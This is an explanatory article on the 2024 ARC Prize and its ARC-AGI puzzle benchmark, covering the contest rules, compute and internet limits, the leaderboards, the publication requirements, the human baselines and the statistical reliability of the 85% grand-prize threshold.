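# The ARC Prize of June 2024 and its 85% grand-prize rule

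## The puzzle test and the prize announced in June 2024

The ARC Prize is a yearly competition for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that solve visual puzzles. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched it on 11 June 2024 with a little over $1 million. About half of it was for an open-source program that could solve 85% of a hidden set of 100 puzzles. People find the puzzles easy, but the best program at the time solved only about a third of the hidden ones. Chollet and Knoop thought that closing this gap would be a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as a system that efficiently learns new skills and solves problems nobody prepared it for.

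The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet published in 2019 and the organisers renamed ARC-AGI for the prize. It is now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from harder successors. AI scores on it were far from saturation in June 2024, but *PotARCin* (2026) describes more recent scores as close to saturation.

### How a puzzle works

Each puzzle, or task, consists of pairs of coloured grids. *ARC Prize 2024*, the report on the first season by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), describes the format. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten values, shown as colours. The median task has three worked examples, each showing an input grid and the output grid that the task's rule produces from it. The solver then gets a new input grid and two attempts at producing its output. The rules range from counting objects to continuing a line that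 bounces off the edges, as Dynamically Typed's *Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* noted in 2019.

An invented puzzle in the same style shows what the solver has to do. In the first example, the input is a seven-by-seven black grid with a ring of eight green cells around the middle cell. In the output, the middle cell is yellow. Several rules would fit: colour the middle of the grid, colour the middle of any green shape, or colour whatever green cells enclose. The second example has a green ring off to one side and a green U, open at the top. The ring fills with yellow and the U stays empty, which eliminates the first two rules. In the third example, a large, crooked loop encloses five black cells and all five turn yellow, so the rule cannot be one yellow cell per loop. The test grid is bigger and holds four loops, one of which has a gap. The correct answer fills the three closed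 loops with yellow and leaves the fourth empty. A single wrong cell makes the whole answer incorrect, and the next task will use a rule unrelated to loops.

Chollet wrote 1,000 tasks. He released 400 easier ones for training and 400 harder ones for public evaluation, and never published the other 200, according to Melanie Mitchell's sympathetic outside account, *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024). The contests drew their 100 scoring tasks from those 200.

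### Why Chollet wanted a test nobody could prepare for

The reasoning goes back to *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper in which Chollet (2019) introduced the puzzles. AI researchers had mostly measured skill at particular tasks. But a system can be skilled because its designers built in the answers, or because it trained on so much data that it has little left to work out. With enough built-in answers or training data, it can reach any level of skill at a task its makers know in advance. In *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me* (2024), Greg Kamradt gives the common example of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could not play checkers.

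Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a given scope of tasks. The definition accounts for priors (the knowledge a system starts with), experience (the data or practice it gets) and generalisation difficulty (how far the test situations differ from anything it has met). In the formal version, each task contributes roughly the ratio of generalisation difficulty to priors plus experience, and intelligence is a weighted average of these contributions over the scope. If two systems reach the same skill at the same task, the one that needed less prior knowledge and experience is more intelligent.

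Knoop put the idea more loosely in Sequoia Capital's *Zapier's Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, a podcast recorded two weeks after the launch. Knoop said that a person can learn a new card game in about an hour, but that nobody could simply retrain a system built to win at one game to play another. This is an overstatement, since DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned go, chess and shogi with a single algorithm by 2017. However, AlphaZero needed millions of practice games for each, and Chollet's definition is about efficiency.

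To measure efficiency, a test has to limit priors and experience. The ARC puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as a sense of objects, counting, symmetry and simple physics, which Chollet thinks children have by the age of four. Experience is limited to a few examples per task. Because each task has its own rule and the tasks that decide the result stay secret, programmers cannot write the solutions into a program beforehand.

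Chollet conceded to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the launch-day interview *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop* (2024), that the design was imperfect because some tasks resembled each other more than he had intended. Someone who generated hundreds of millions of similar puzzles and trained a system on them could probably score highly through overlap alone, which Chollet regarded as cheating.

Others doubt the definition itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence, but questions whether intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that Chollet, by tying the definition to one class of abstract puzzle, may have built a test of aptitude at that class. The second objection matters more for a competition, because a prize for a score pays for aptitude at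 the puzzles whether or not it reflects a more general ability.

### Four years of slow progress

Chollet ran the first contest in 2020 on Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions, largely to find out whether someone could beat the puzzles with a trick. The prize money was about $20,000. The winner, who competed as "icecuber", solved 20% of the hidden tasks by ARC Prize's own history of the contests, or 20.6% in the more exact figure that Chollet and colleagues give. GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released that year, scored zero on the public tasks. (A large language model, or LLM, learns to continue text from an enormous body of writing.)

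The Swiss non-profit Lab42 then joined Chollet to hold two more contests, called ARCathon. The first, in 2022, drew 118 teams, and the second drew more than 265. The earlier contests offered between $20,000 and $100,000 each. Sources disagree about the record score by the end of 2023. ARC Prize's history lists two teams tied for first place at 30%, Chollet and colleagues give 33% in one place and 34.3% in another, and Knoop and Mitchell each say 34%. Some of these figures may be contest results, and others may be the best score anyone had reached by a later date.

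Whichever figure is right, the rise was small, and probably smaller than the usual comparison of 20% with 34% implies. Mitchell reports that a combination of the two best methods from 2020 already solved 31%. LLMs without special prompting still solved only about 10%, even on the easier training tasks.

### The launch and the reasons for it

Knoop had read Chollet's paper during the pandemic and put it aside. In January 2022 a paper on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, convinced him that he had underrated these models. He gave up his executive role at Zapier to do AI research there. When he came back to ARC, he expected scores to have risen sharply to human level, as they had on other tests, but ARC scores had barely moved. Few of the people he asked had heard of the benchmark. Early in 2024 he flew to meet Chollet with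 some ideas for solving it, and asked why it was so obscure. Chollet answered that researchers flock to benchmarks that somebody has already begun to solve.

The two decided to make it famous. Knoop recruited Kamradt and Bryan Landers to help run a competition. Kamradt writes that they modelled it on the prize Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross had set up for reading the charred scrolls of Herculaneum. Kaggle hosted the competition and ran the entries on its own machines, with limited hardware and no internet access. According to ARC Prize, the prize pool was the largest on Kaggle at launch. Knoop wrote for ARC Prize (2024) the day after the launch that he had put in $1 million himself.

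The prize's slogan was "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." Chollet saw LLMs as huge stores of memorised patterns. He said in The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research* that they work well on familiar problems but not on problems with any novelty. He also thought they had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" by drawing money and talent into variations on one approach. Knoop added that leading laboratories had stopped publishing. The reports on OpenAI's GPT-4 and on parts of Google's Gemini left out the technical detail, although open publication had produced the transformer, the design on which all these models rest. Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years, but he gave no calculation for this estimate. As a remedy, he and Knoop proposed making winners publish their code.

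The claim about secrecy is easy to document. The claim that progress had stalled is less certain, since it rested on a single benchmark at a time when scores on most others were climbing fast. Knoop's account weakens it further, because if hardly anyone knew about the puzzles, slow progress on them might show only that hardly anyone was trying. Chollet, however, said that the big laboratories had tried and kept their bad results to themselves. A large prize was a sensible way to test the claim. If many more people tried the puzzles and still failed, the claim would gain support, and if someone found a shortcut, Chollet would learn that his test was flawed.

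### Patel's objections

Patel argued the other side for most of the launch-day interview. He first said that a language model received each grid as a string of digits, which a person would struggle with too, so models that could handle images natively might soon do far better. Chollet replied that the grids were small, used only ten symbols and were easy to write out as a sequence. He said models could solve slight variations of tasks they had trained on, which suggested that they could read the grids well enough, but they failed on tasks unlike any they had seen.

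Patel noted that Jack Cole's team, MindsAI, held the current record of about 35% with a model of 240 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The leading models of the day were about a thousand times larger. Patel said scores on other benchmarks had risen slowly and then jumped, and he saw no reason why this one should differ. Chollet pointed out that Cole had trained the model on millions of generated ARC-like puzzles, far more than any child sees. Cole had also let the model keep adjusting its parameters on each test puzzle, whereas the parameters of ordinary LLMs stayed fixed after training. Without this adjustment, the score fell to 1 or 2%.

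Patel and Chollet differed mainly on how hard it would be to add some form of adaptation or deliberate search to large models. Patel's acquaintances in the field also expected to add it, and they thought doing so would be fairly straightforward. Chollet considered it the whole problem and thought storing patterns was the easy part. Both accepted that only experience would settle the question.

Patel and Chollet made less progress on whether novelty mattered in practice. Patel asked when in the working day a manager would notice that a programmer was an LLM. Chollet said probably on the first day, and predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years. He accepted that memorisation could automate many jobs, provided that nothing in them changed. Patel brought up Gemini 1.5, which had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers from a grammar book and a dictionary.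 Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. Patel objected that Chollet called it interpolation whenever a model handled something new.

The protest was fair, because Chollet could always suggest a template that nobody had found, and the training data were too large for anyone to prove him wrong. His better evidence was a prediction about the Caesar cipher that others could check. The cipher replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at nine, though the procedure is the same.

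He also said he would change his mind if an LLM scored 80% on ARC within a year without having trained on material made to anticipate the test. He doubted this would happen, but said that if it did, AI would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI. A score alone cannot show whether a model trained on such material.

Patel still regretted that the contest shut out the largest models. The organisers had just opened a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, where entrants could use them. About a week after the launch, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research announced a score of around 50% on a sample of the public tasks. According to Mitchell, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote some 5,000 programs per puzzle and then revised the most promising. Patel's side could cite this as an off-the-shelf model doing well, but Mitchell doubted that so much trial and error involved any abstraction at all.

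Mitchell also disliked the new name, because solving ARC need not lead to AGI. She invoked Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In his post for ARC Prize, Knoop replied to such critics that beating the puzzles was necessary for AGI but not sufficient. This claim is much weaker than the publicity suggested and easier to defend.

### Where the money was to go

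On launch day, Knoop told Patel that the prize pool was a little over $1 million, including $500,000 for the first team to reach 85%. He said another $100,000 would be awarded that year regardless. By early October 2024, the figures on ARC Prize's home page had changed.

| Purpose | Launch day, June 2024 | Early October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grand prize, for reaching 85% | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Progress prizes, for top scores and papers | $100,000 | $125,000 |
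| ARC-AGI-Pub | not itemised | $150,000 |
| Improving the benchmark | not itemised | $75,000 |
| Events | not itemised | $75,000 |

The increase came during the competition, probably in August or September, since Mitchell's article still gives $500,000 and ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 5* (2024) recommended that article on 2 August. Knoop had said in the interview, "If ARC survives three months from here, we'll up the prize", and three months from the launch was 11 September. The most likely reason for the increase is that the organisers were keeping that promise. They may not have needed new money, because the October items add up to $1,025,000, which is also "a little over a million". They may instead have assigned funds that they had left open in June.

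The $150,000 for ARC-AGI-Pub was a fund for checking results. An entrant with a verified new high score could reclaim up to $2,500 in computing costs, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 2* (2024) stated that this leaderboard carried no prizes. Competitors could win the other $725,000, but only $125,000 of it was available if nobody reached 85%. That $125,000 consisted of $50,000 for scores and $75,000 for papers. According to ARC Prize's list of winners, the best-scoring team of 2024 received $25,000, the runner-up $10,000 and the next three $5,000 each, while the three winning papers earned $50,000, $20,000 and $5,000.

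Under the written rules that ARC Prize published for the 2025 season, the organisers would wait until the end of the season and divide the grand prize among the teams above 85%, up to a maximum of five. Knoop's phrase about the first team suggests a single winner instead. An even five-way split of $600,000 would come to $120,000 a team. Under such a rule, a team gained nothing by passing 85% before its rivals, and its share shrank with each additional team that qualified.

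In the first day, many people told Knoop that $1 million was tiny beside the value of AGI, if the contest were to produce it. A company that found the answer would have every reason to keep it secret. Knoop replied for ARC Prize that if somebody beat the puzzles in private, the prize would stay open until someone else reproduced the work in public. The money was meant to make researchers aware of the problem and willing to try new ideas, and he argued that a small sum could do much to achieve that. The early entry figures support this argument. The contest had 700 entrants after a day, and by 5 July it had 6,539 entrants and 434 teams, well above the 265 or so that took part in all of ARCathon 2023.

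## How an entry was run, scored and made eligible

A team entering the 2024 competition uploaded a notebook (a document of runnable code) to Kaggle, along with the weights, or trained parameters, of any model the code used. Kaggle ran the notebook on the 100 private tasks, which the team never saw, and posted the result on the leaderboard as a single percentage. The team could then improve the program and submit it again. When entries closed on 10 November, 1,451 teams had made 19,423 submissions, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024). The December announcement of the winners gives slightly lower totals, perhaps because the organisers had removed some entries.

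### Seven minutes per task

Each notebook could run for up to 12 hours on one P100, a graphics processor that Nvidia introduced in 2016. This allowed an average of 7.2 minutes for each of the 100 tasks. Within that time the program could do almost anything, including further training on the examples in the hidden tasks.

In July 2024 Knoop discussed the rules with the podcaster Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize*. Labenz thought the P100's 16 gigabytes of memory could hold a language model of about 8 billion parameters, but not one much bigger. Knoop guessed that a model that size would be enough, and that the winning system would consist of a 7-billion-parameter model and 10,000 lines of code.

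Estimates of a run's cost vary with how it is calculated. Labenz estimated about $1 for someone who owned the chip and used it for two years. Knoop thought renting a chip for 12 hours would cost $20 or $30, and Chollet and colleagues put the cost at about $10. Kaggle donated the machines, so teams paid nothing for the scored runs.

Kaggle may have offered a pair of other GPUs as an alternative to the single P100. *Iteration 01 architects baseline*, a later entrant's notes on reusing the 2024 winners' code, implies that the code split its work between two GPUs.

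For 2025 the organisers moved to four newer L4 GPUs. ARC Prize said these doubled the computing power, and valued it at about $50 a run. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the notebook now had to solve 240 tasks in its 12 hours, so the average time available fell to three minutes per task.

### How Kaggle counted the percentage

A program gives two answers for each test grid, and the grid counts as solved if either answer is entirely correct. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* says a task has one to three test grids, usually one. A program can therefore earn partial credit on a task with more than one grid, which is how the winning score in 2024 could be 53.5% on a set of 100 tasks.

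Sources describe the scoring differently. *Business Understanding*, a 2024 entrant's notes that appear to copy Kaggle's instructions, gives the score as the number of solved grids divided by the total number of test grids. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), which concerns ARC-AGI-2, describes an average over tasks, in which a program that solves one of a task's two grids gets half a point for that task.

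Counting by grid and counting by task can give different scores. Suppose 96 tasks have one test grid each and four have two, making 104 grids. A program that solves 53 of the single-grid tasks and one grid of a two-grid task scores 54 out of 104 by grid, or 51.9%, but 53.5 out of 100 by task, or 53.5%.

The top two scores of 2024 were 53.5% and 55.5%. Counting by task would produce half points like these, so Kaggle probably counted that way, although ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the page for the 2026 contest, still describes an average across test outputs. If Kaggle did count by task, a program could reach 85% by solving 85 tasks completely, or by solving 84 and half of each of two others.

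### Four sets of tasks

The organisers divided the tasks into four sets according to who could see them. Three date from 2019, and the organisers added the semi-private set in June 2024 to test commercial models.

| Set | Tasks | Who has access | What it guards against | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400, easier | Anyone | Failure through unfamiliarity with the format | Programs can memorise the answers |
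| Public evaluation | 400, harder | Anyone | Mistaking success on easy tasks for progress | The answers are on GitHub, a common source of training data |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | ARC Prize, and companies whose models it tests | Scores inflated by published answers | A company could keep the tasks |
| Private evaluation | 100 | A few trusted people, and Kaggle's offline machines | Leaks to companies, as well as memorised answers | Repeated scoring gives entrants hints |

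The results of running older programs and commercial models on ARC Prize's new semi-private set showed why a hidden set was necessary. The program that won the 2020 contest solved 39% of the public evaluation tasks but only 17% of the semi-private ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21% to 14%. The organisers suggested that the models might have trained on the public answers, that the programs might fit the public tasks too closely, or that the public tasks were easier. They also noted that the sets were small. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations and contained no language model, so training data scraped from GitHub cannot explain its drop.

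ARC Prize has to trust companies with the semi-private set, because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to the company that runs it. ARC Prize now requires these companies to agree not to retain any data, but accepts that some tasks may leak over time. The organisers used the private set to decide the prizes because it is never sent to these companies.

### Why there was no internet access

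ARC Prize barred internet access to reduce cheating and contamination and to make the scores more credible. A notebook with an internet connection could send the hidden tasks to the people who wrote it. Even a program not designed to cheat would have to send every task to OpenAI if it called GPT-4o.

Teams could not use GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, because these ran only on their makers' servers. They could still use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The organisers named Meta's Llama 3 as an example, and Knoop confirmed to Labenz that entrants could use pretrained models and licensed software if the licence permitted it.

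The main objection is that the contest measured only what downloadable models could do. In the comments on *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Ryan Greenblatt's account of the GPT-4o experiment, one reader suggested that the best systems might reach a high score a year or more before any eligible model, and Greenblatt thought this likely.

The objection is correct, but the organisers seem to have had no practical alternative. If they had asked companies to install their models on a sealed machine, the companies would have had to hand over their most valuable property for a prize of a few hundred thousand dollars. Because of the rule, a year without a winner showed that no eligible program had reached 85%, but left open whether a commercial model could.

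### Why computing power was limited

Knoop called the hardware limit the most common complaint on the first day. His main defence was that Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns efficiency. Without a limit, a program could try enormous numbers of candidate rules until one fitted the examples, whereas a person considers perhaps three to five. The limit also had a practical purpose, because Kaggle was paying for the machines. Knoop admitted that nobody knew how much computing the puzzles required, and promised to raise the limit over time. The organisers had already roughly doubled the computing power for 2024, because the best program of 2023 had used all the time available on a weaker chip.

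When the organisers introduced the second leaderboard, they wrote that blind search "wouldn't even be that expensive" for someone with a data centre. But in September 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per task, and said that practicality alone ruled it out. Chollet and colleagues estimated that reaching 85% by such a search would cost millions of dollars. On Kaggle, a notebook would have had to write and check about 230,000 programs a second to try 100 million in 7.2 minutes.

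Greenblatt's measurements suggest that the organisers had the right order of magnitude for the number of programs needed, at least when GPT-4o writes them. With one version of the prompt, 2,048 programs per task solved 34% of a sample of public tasks, and each doubling added about three percentage points. At that rate, reaching 85% would take 17 more doublings, or about 270 million programs per task. This is only a rough check, because Greenblatt warned that the trend could not continue forever, as it would eventually pass 100%.

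Labenz noticed a weakness in the efficiency argument. The rules limited computing only while the program was running on Kaggle, so before submitting, a team could train its model for as long and on as much data as it liked. Knoop confirmed this and compared the training to evolution, which had used the energy of countless generations to develop the human brain before anyone attempted a puzzle.

Chollet's definition of intelligence penalises a system for the knowledge and experience it needs, but the rules limited neither. A model that had practised on millions of generated puzzles could enter on the same terms as one that had seen only the 400 training tasks. The compute limit made blind search impractical and favoured programs that needed little compute, which were not necessarily the ones that had learned from the least data.

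A fixed hardware limit also becomes less strict as models improve. In 2026 *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on the current contest's four L4 chips. It produced about 490 tokens (word fragments) a second, enough for roughly 62,000 tokens of reasoning on each test grid. The model is much larger than Labenz thought could fit on the 2024 machine.

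Greenblatt objected to the limit for a different reason. If a method works today at ten times the cost of human labour, it will probably become much cheaper within a few years, so a contest with looser limits would give earlier warning of what AI can do. This is a good reason to test expensive systems as well, but a weaker reason to give them the prize, because the team with the most money would then have an advantage.

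### The second leaderboard and Greenblatt's result

The organisers responded to both complaints with ARC-AGI-Pub, the leaderboard open to commercial models. Entrants there could use the internet and spend up to $10,000 on a run. The organisers described this as about 1,000 times the Kaggle budget, which follows from their estimate of $10 for a Kaggle run. At Knoop's rental prices, the ratio would be closer to 400.

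An entrant published code and reported a score on the 400 public evaluation tasks. ARC Prize then ran the code on the 100 semi-private tasks to check that the two scores roughly agreed.

Greenblatt's method, described in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, was the first new one on the leaderboard. It gave GPT-4o each puzzle as both images and text, because GPT-4o often misread the colours in images of grids larger than 12 by 12. GPT-4o reasoned about the rule before writing each Python program. The system then picked the 12 most promising of the roughly 5,000 programs, showed GPT-4o where their output was wrong and asked for about 3,000 corrections in total. It chose the final answers by majority vote among the programs that reproduced all the worked examples.

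Without the corrections, the method solved 37% of the 100 sampled tasks instead of 50%. Greenblatt had allowed three answers per test grid. With the two that Kaggle allowed, the method scored 48%. The standard error was about five percentage points.

ARC Prize verified a smaller version, with 2,048 programs per task, at 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the semi-private ones. GPT-4o's training data probably included the published puzzles, and Knoop suspected that it also included programs people had written to solve them. If the method had depended heavily on memorized answers, its score should have fallen on the unpublished tasks, as Claude's did.

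Greenblatt thought the result refuted Chollet's claim that language models learn nothing while they are running. The argument is that the following three statements cannot all be true:

- Solving half of these puzzles requires at least a little learning on each one.
- Picking the best of about 6,000 programs does not count as learning.
- Language models never learn while they run.

Greenblatt accepted the first two and rejected the last. A set of 6,000 random Python programs would almost never include the right one, so GPT-4o must have taken something from the examples that brought its guesses close to the rule. Some readers replied that a person who knew the puzzles had designed the whole procedure, and that GPT-4o had done only part of the work. Greenblatt agreed that people deserved some of the credit.

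The result is good evidence against the strongest version of Chollet's claim. It is also consistent with his view that these models adapt poorly to new problems, since a system that needs thousands of attempts at a puzzle is very inefficient by his standards. Greenblatt conceded that GPT-4o was much less competent at learning than a person.

Greenblatt finished the season in third place. Jeremy Berman, co-founder of the start-up Params, led with 53.6% on the semi-private tasks, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Berman's system had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 500 programs per task and repeatedly vary the best ones. A joint team from MIT and Cornell came second with 47.5%. It had scored 62.8% on the public tasks, about 15 points higher. ARC Prize's current policy accepts a gap of at most 10 points for ARC-AGI-1, so the organisers either were more lenient in 2024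 or had not yet set a limit.

The best score on Kaggle was 55.5%, so the two boards finished less than two points apart. ARC Prize (2024) called this surprising because the second board allowed much more computing. However, Berman's leading entry on that board had not used its full allowance. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists its cost as $2,900. (It lists Greenblatt's as $40,000, which is above the limit for a run, but Greenblatt gave the same figure for the whole project, including development.) The two boards also used different tasks, and the organisers had some evidence that the two sets were not equally hard.

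The close finish shows that small models that kept training on each puzzle could keep up with much larger ones that searched through programs. This weakens the complaint that the Kaggle rules had shut out the real contenders, but it does not show that extra computing was useless. Knoop had expected the larger models to lead. He thought that once somebody reached a high score on the open board, others would find a way to do it within the Kaggle limits.

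### Publishing the solution

To win money, a team had to meet the eligibility rules as well as score highly. After entries closed on 10 November, Kaggle and ARC Prize began checking the leading entries, and teams had until 24 November to publish their solutions. The organisers would then go down the ranking, pay the first five teams that qualified, and announce the winners on 6 December.

The day after the launch, Knoop wrote that anyone claiming prize money had to put "fully reproducible methods and code" into the public domain. The more specific 2025 rules required teams to license everything they wrote themselves under terms such as CC0, by which authors give up their copyright, or MIT-0, which lets anyone reuse code without crediting its authors. Code and methods from other people could carry an ordinary open-source licence that allowed public sharing, so a team could build on somebody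 else's open-weight model without having the right to put that model into the public domain.

In the July interview, Labenz asked what would happen if a team got a high score and then raised money for a start-up instead of publishing. Knoop said this might well happen, and that some founders on Twitter were already joking about $10 million salaries for anyone who brought them a solution and kept the code private. He would keep the prize open, and was counting on other teams to try harder once they knew a high score was possible.

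That autumn, MindsAI, which had held the record at the launch, finished first with 55.5%, far below the 85% threshold. It chose not to publish, so it won nothing, and the $25,000 first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. The organisers concluded that their incentives did not suit well-funded start-ups, at least seven of which had changed their plans to work on the puzzles.

MindsAI had good reason to keep its method private. The first prize was small compared with what investors might pay for a promising method, and MindsAI could still get the publicity without sharing it. The organisers had said that only open-source entries would appear on the final leaderboard, but they still reported MindsAI's 55.5% as the new record, so the competition's best-known score came from a system that outsiders could not inspect.

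For 2025 the organisers required teams to publish their solutions before learning their scores on the private tasks. The live leaderboard showed scores on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize had matched the difficulty of the two ARC-AGI-2 sets to within one percentage point, so a team at 85% on the leaderboard would have had a good idea of its private score before publishing. The change affected publicity more than it affected what teams knew, since a team that kept its code secret could no longer get an official private score to advertise. ARC Prize kept the rule for 2026, when it also said it would remove prize-eligible teams that refused to publish.

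MindsAI entered again in 2025 and this time published its code and a paper. ARC Prize (2025) lists it in third place, with a score of 12.64% on the harder puzzles and a prize of $5,000. The new rule may have influenced its decision to publish, but MindsAI also had less to protect than in 2024, when it had the best score in the contest.

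## Why the target was 85%, and what such a score shows

At the launch, the organisers said that people scored between 85% and 100% on the puzzles, and they gave 85% as the human average on the public evaluation set. A reader named Max pointed out that published studies had tested people only on the easier training tasks. The next day, Knoop took the blame in the post for ARC Prize and corrected the website.

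Knoop now called the target "somewhat arbitrary". He said people could solve every task, since human checkers had verified them all, and that the organisers had considered a target of 95 to 100%. They chose 85% partly because of the existing research. They also thought it was high enough to count the benchmark as solved, but low enough to allow for flaws in it.

The research was a poor reason for choosing 85%, because it was the training-task result that the organisers had just admitted to misapplying. Allowing for flawed tasks was a better reason, but it does not justify 85% in particular. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tested the private set scored 97% and 98%, and together solved all 100 tasks. If 15 of the tasks had been faulty, these two people are very unlikely to have found the intended answers so often. A target of 95% would have left enough room for flaws.

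### The study behind the number

Mitchell was not sure why the organisers had picked 85%, but connected it to a figure of 84% from a New York University study, *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021). The researchers recruited 95 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person tried ten puzzles from a pool of 40, with three attempts at each. On average, 83.8% of the people who tried a puzzle solved it.

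Several features of the study made this figure higher than it would have been on the hidden tasks. All 40 puzzles came from the easier training set. The researchers also left out any puzzle with more than one test grid or with an output larger than 15 by 15 cells, and they allowed one more attempt than the prize did. The program that won the 2020 contest solved 57.5% of the same 40 puzzles, compared with about 20% of the hidden ones. Part of that difference may be because its author had studied the training tasks, but the 40 puzzles were probably much easier too.

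### What later tests of people found

Three months after the launch, several of the same researchers published a much larger study, *H-ARC*. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) paid online workers $10 to attempt puzzles, usually five each, drawn from all 800 public tasks. ARC Prize ran its own tests for the harder successor set. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, 407 people worked in a conference room in 90-minute sessions and received $115 to $150 for attending, plus $5 for each task they solved.

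| People | Puzzles | Average score | Solved by at least one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 online workers (Johnson and colleagues) | 40 easier training tasks | 83.8% | 100% |
| 783 online workers (LeGris and colleagues) | 400 training tasks | 76.2% | 98.8% |
| 946 online workers (LeGris and colleagues) | 400 public evaluation tasks | 64.2% | 98.8% |
| Two testers (Chollet and colleagues) | 100 private tasks | 97% and 98% | 100% |
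| 407 members of the public (*ARC-AGI-2*) | ARC-AGI-2 | 66% of test grids attempted | 100%, as a condition of inclusion |

The averages for online workers allow three attempts. With two attempts, as in the prize, workers averaged 60.2% on the public evaluation tasks, so the organisers' original figure for the human average was about 25 points too high.

"Human level" on ARC-AGI-1 could therefore mean about 60% for an average online worker, 97% or 98% for a strong solver, or nearly 100% for a group. Greenblatt's GPT-4o system solved 42% of the public evaluation tasks, which was 18 points below the average worker but 56 points below the 97.8% of tasks that at least one worker solved within two attempts. The best program in the 2024 contest scored 55.5% on the private set, which may have been close to what an average worker would have scored. But nobody has tested ordinary people on those 100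 tasks, and the organisers believe they are harder than the public ones.

The online human average partly measures effort. Of the 946 people given evaluation tasks, 242 did not finish. Counting every missing answer as a failure would lower the average to 55.9%, and counting every one as a success would raise it to 68.9%. About a third of the workers solved everything they tried, while a sixth solved nothing. LeGris and colleagues warn that the average is not a universal estimate of human ability and could have been different with other pay or time pressure.

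The group figure is generous in a different way, because ten people with two attempts each can offer 20 answers to a puzzle, and the group succeeds if any one is right. A program in the contest gets only two attempts. The group result is good evidence that the puzzles are solvable, but it does not show that any one person could solve 98% of them. The two private-set testers did reach that level, but the organisers have published nothing about who they were.

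The 100% human score for ARC-AGI-2 follows from how the organisers chose the tasks. They kept a task only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts. About nine or ten people tried each task. *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that some very hard tasks would pass this filter by luck. If only one person in nine could solve a task, a panel of nine would still contain two or more solvers about 26% of the time. It estimates from the organisers' own chart that the average participant solved at most 53% of the semi-private tasks, although the official leaderboard lists the human panel at 100%.

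The organisers have since moved their human baseline closer to the typical person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* changed the baseline for ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark made of interactive environments, from the second-best player on each level to the median player.

The claim that the puzzles are easy depends on how people's time is measured. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 on an ARC-AGI-2 task. But the online workers took an average of 6 minutes 39 seconds per attempt on the public evaluation tasks. They spent much of this time drawing the answer. The researchers estimated the thinking time behind correct answers at about a minute and a half, still three times the organisers' figure. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers' earlier paper gives an average of 2.7 minutes, or 162 seconds, rather than 300.

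### How much of a score could be luck

A program's score on 100 tasks is only an estimate of how it would do on other tasks of the same kind. Suppose the tasks are a random sample from a large pool, and ignore the half points that some tasks allow. If a program can solve a proportion *p* of the pool, its score on *n* tasks has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For *p* = 0.85 and *n* = 100, this is √(0.1275/100), or about 3.6 percentage points.

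The same assumptions give the probability that a program passes:

| Proportion of the pool the program can solve | Chance of scoring 85 or more out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 75% | 1% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 85% | 57% |
| 90% | 96% |

A program with a true accuracy of 85% would miss the grand prize more than four times in ten, and one with a true accuracy of 80% would win it about one time in eight. A score of 85% has a standard 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 91%. The rule distinguishes a 75% program from a 90% one very well, but it cannot reliably distinguish an 80% program from an 85% one.

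A lucky pass becomes more likely when many teams are close to 85%. If ten teams each had a program that solved 80% of tasks on average, and each faced its own random set of 100 tasks, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one passed. In the real contest every team faced the same tasks, so their scores would have tended to rise and fall together, and the chance would have been lower.

Adding tasks reduces the standard error slowly. At a true rate of 85%, it falls to 3.3 points with the 120 private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Reducing it to one point would take 1,275 tasks, more than Chollet wrote for all of ARC-AGI-1.

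### What the organisers admitted about the hidden tasks

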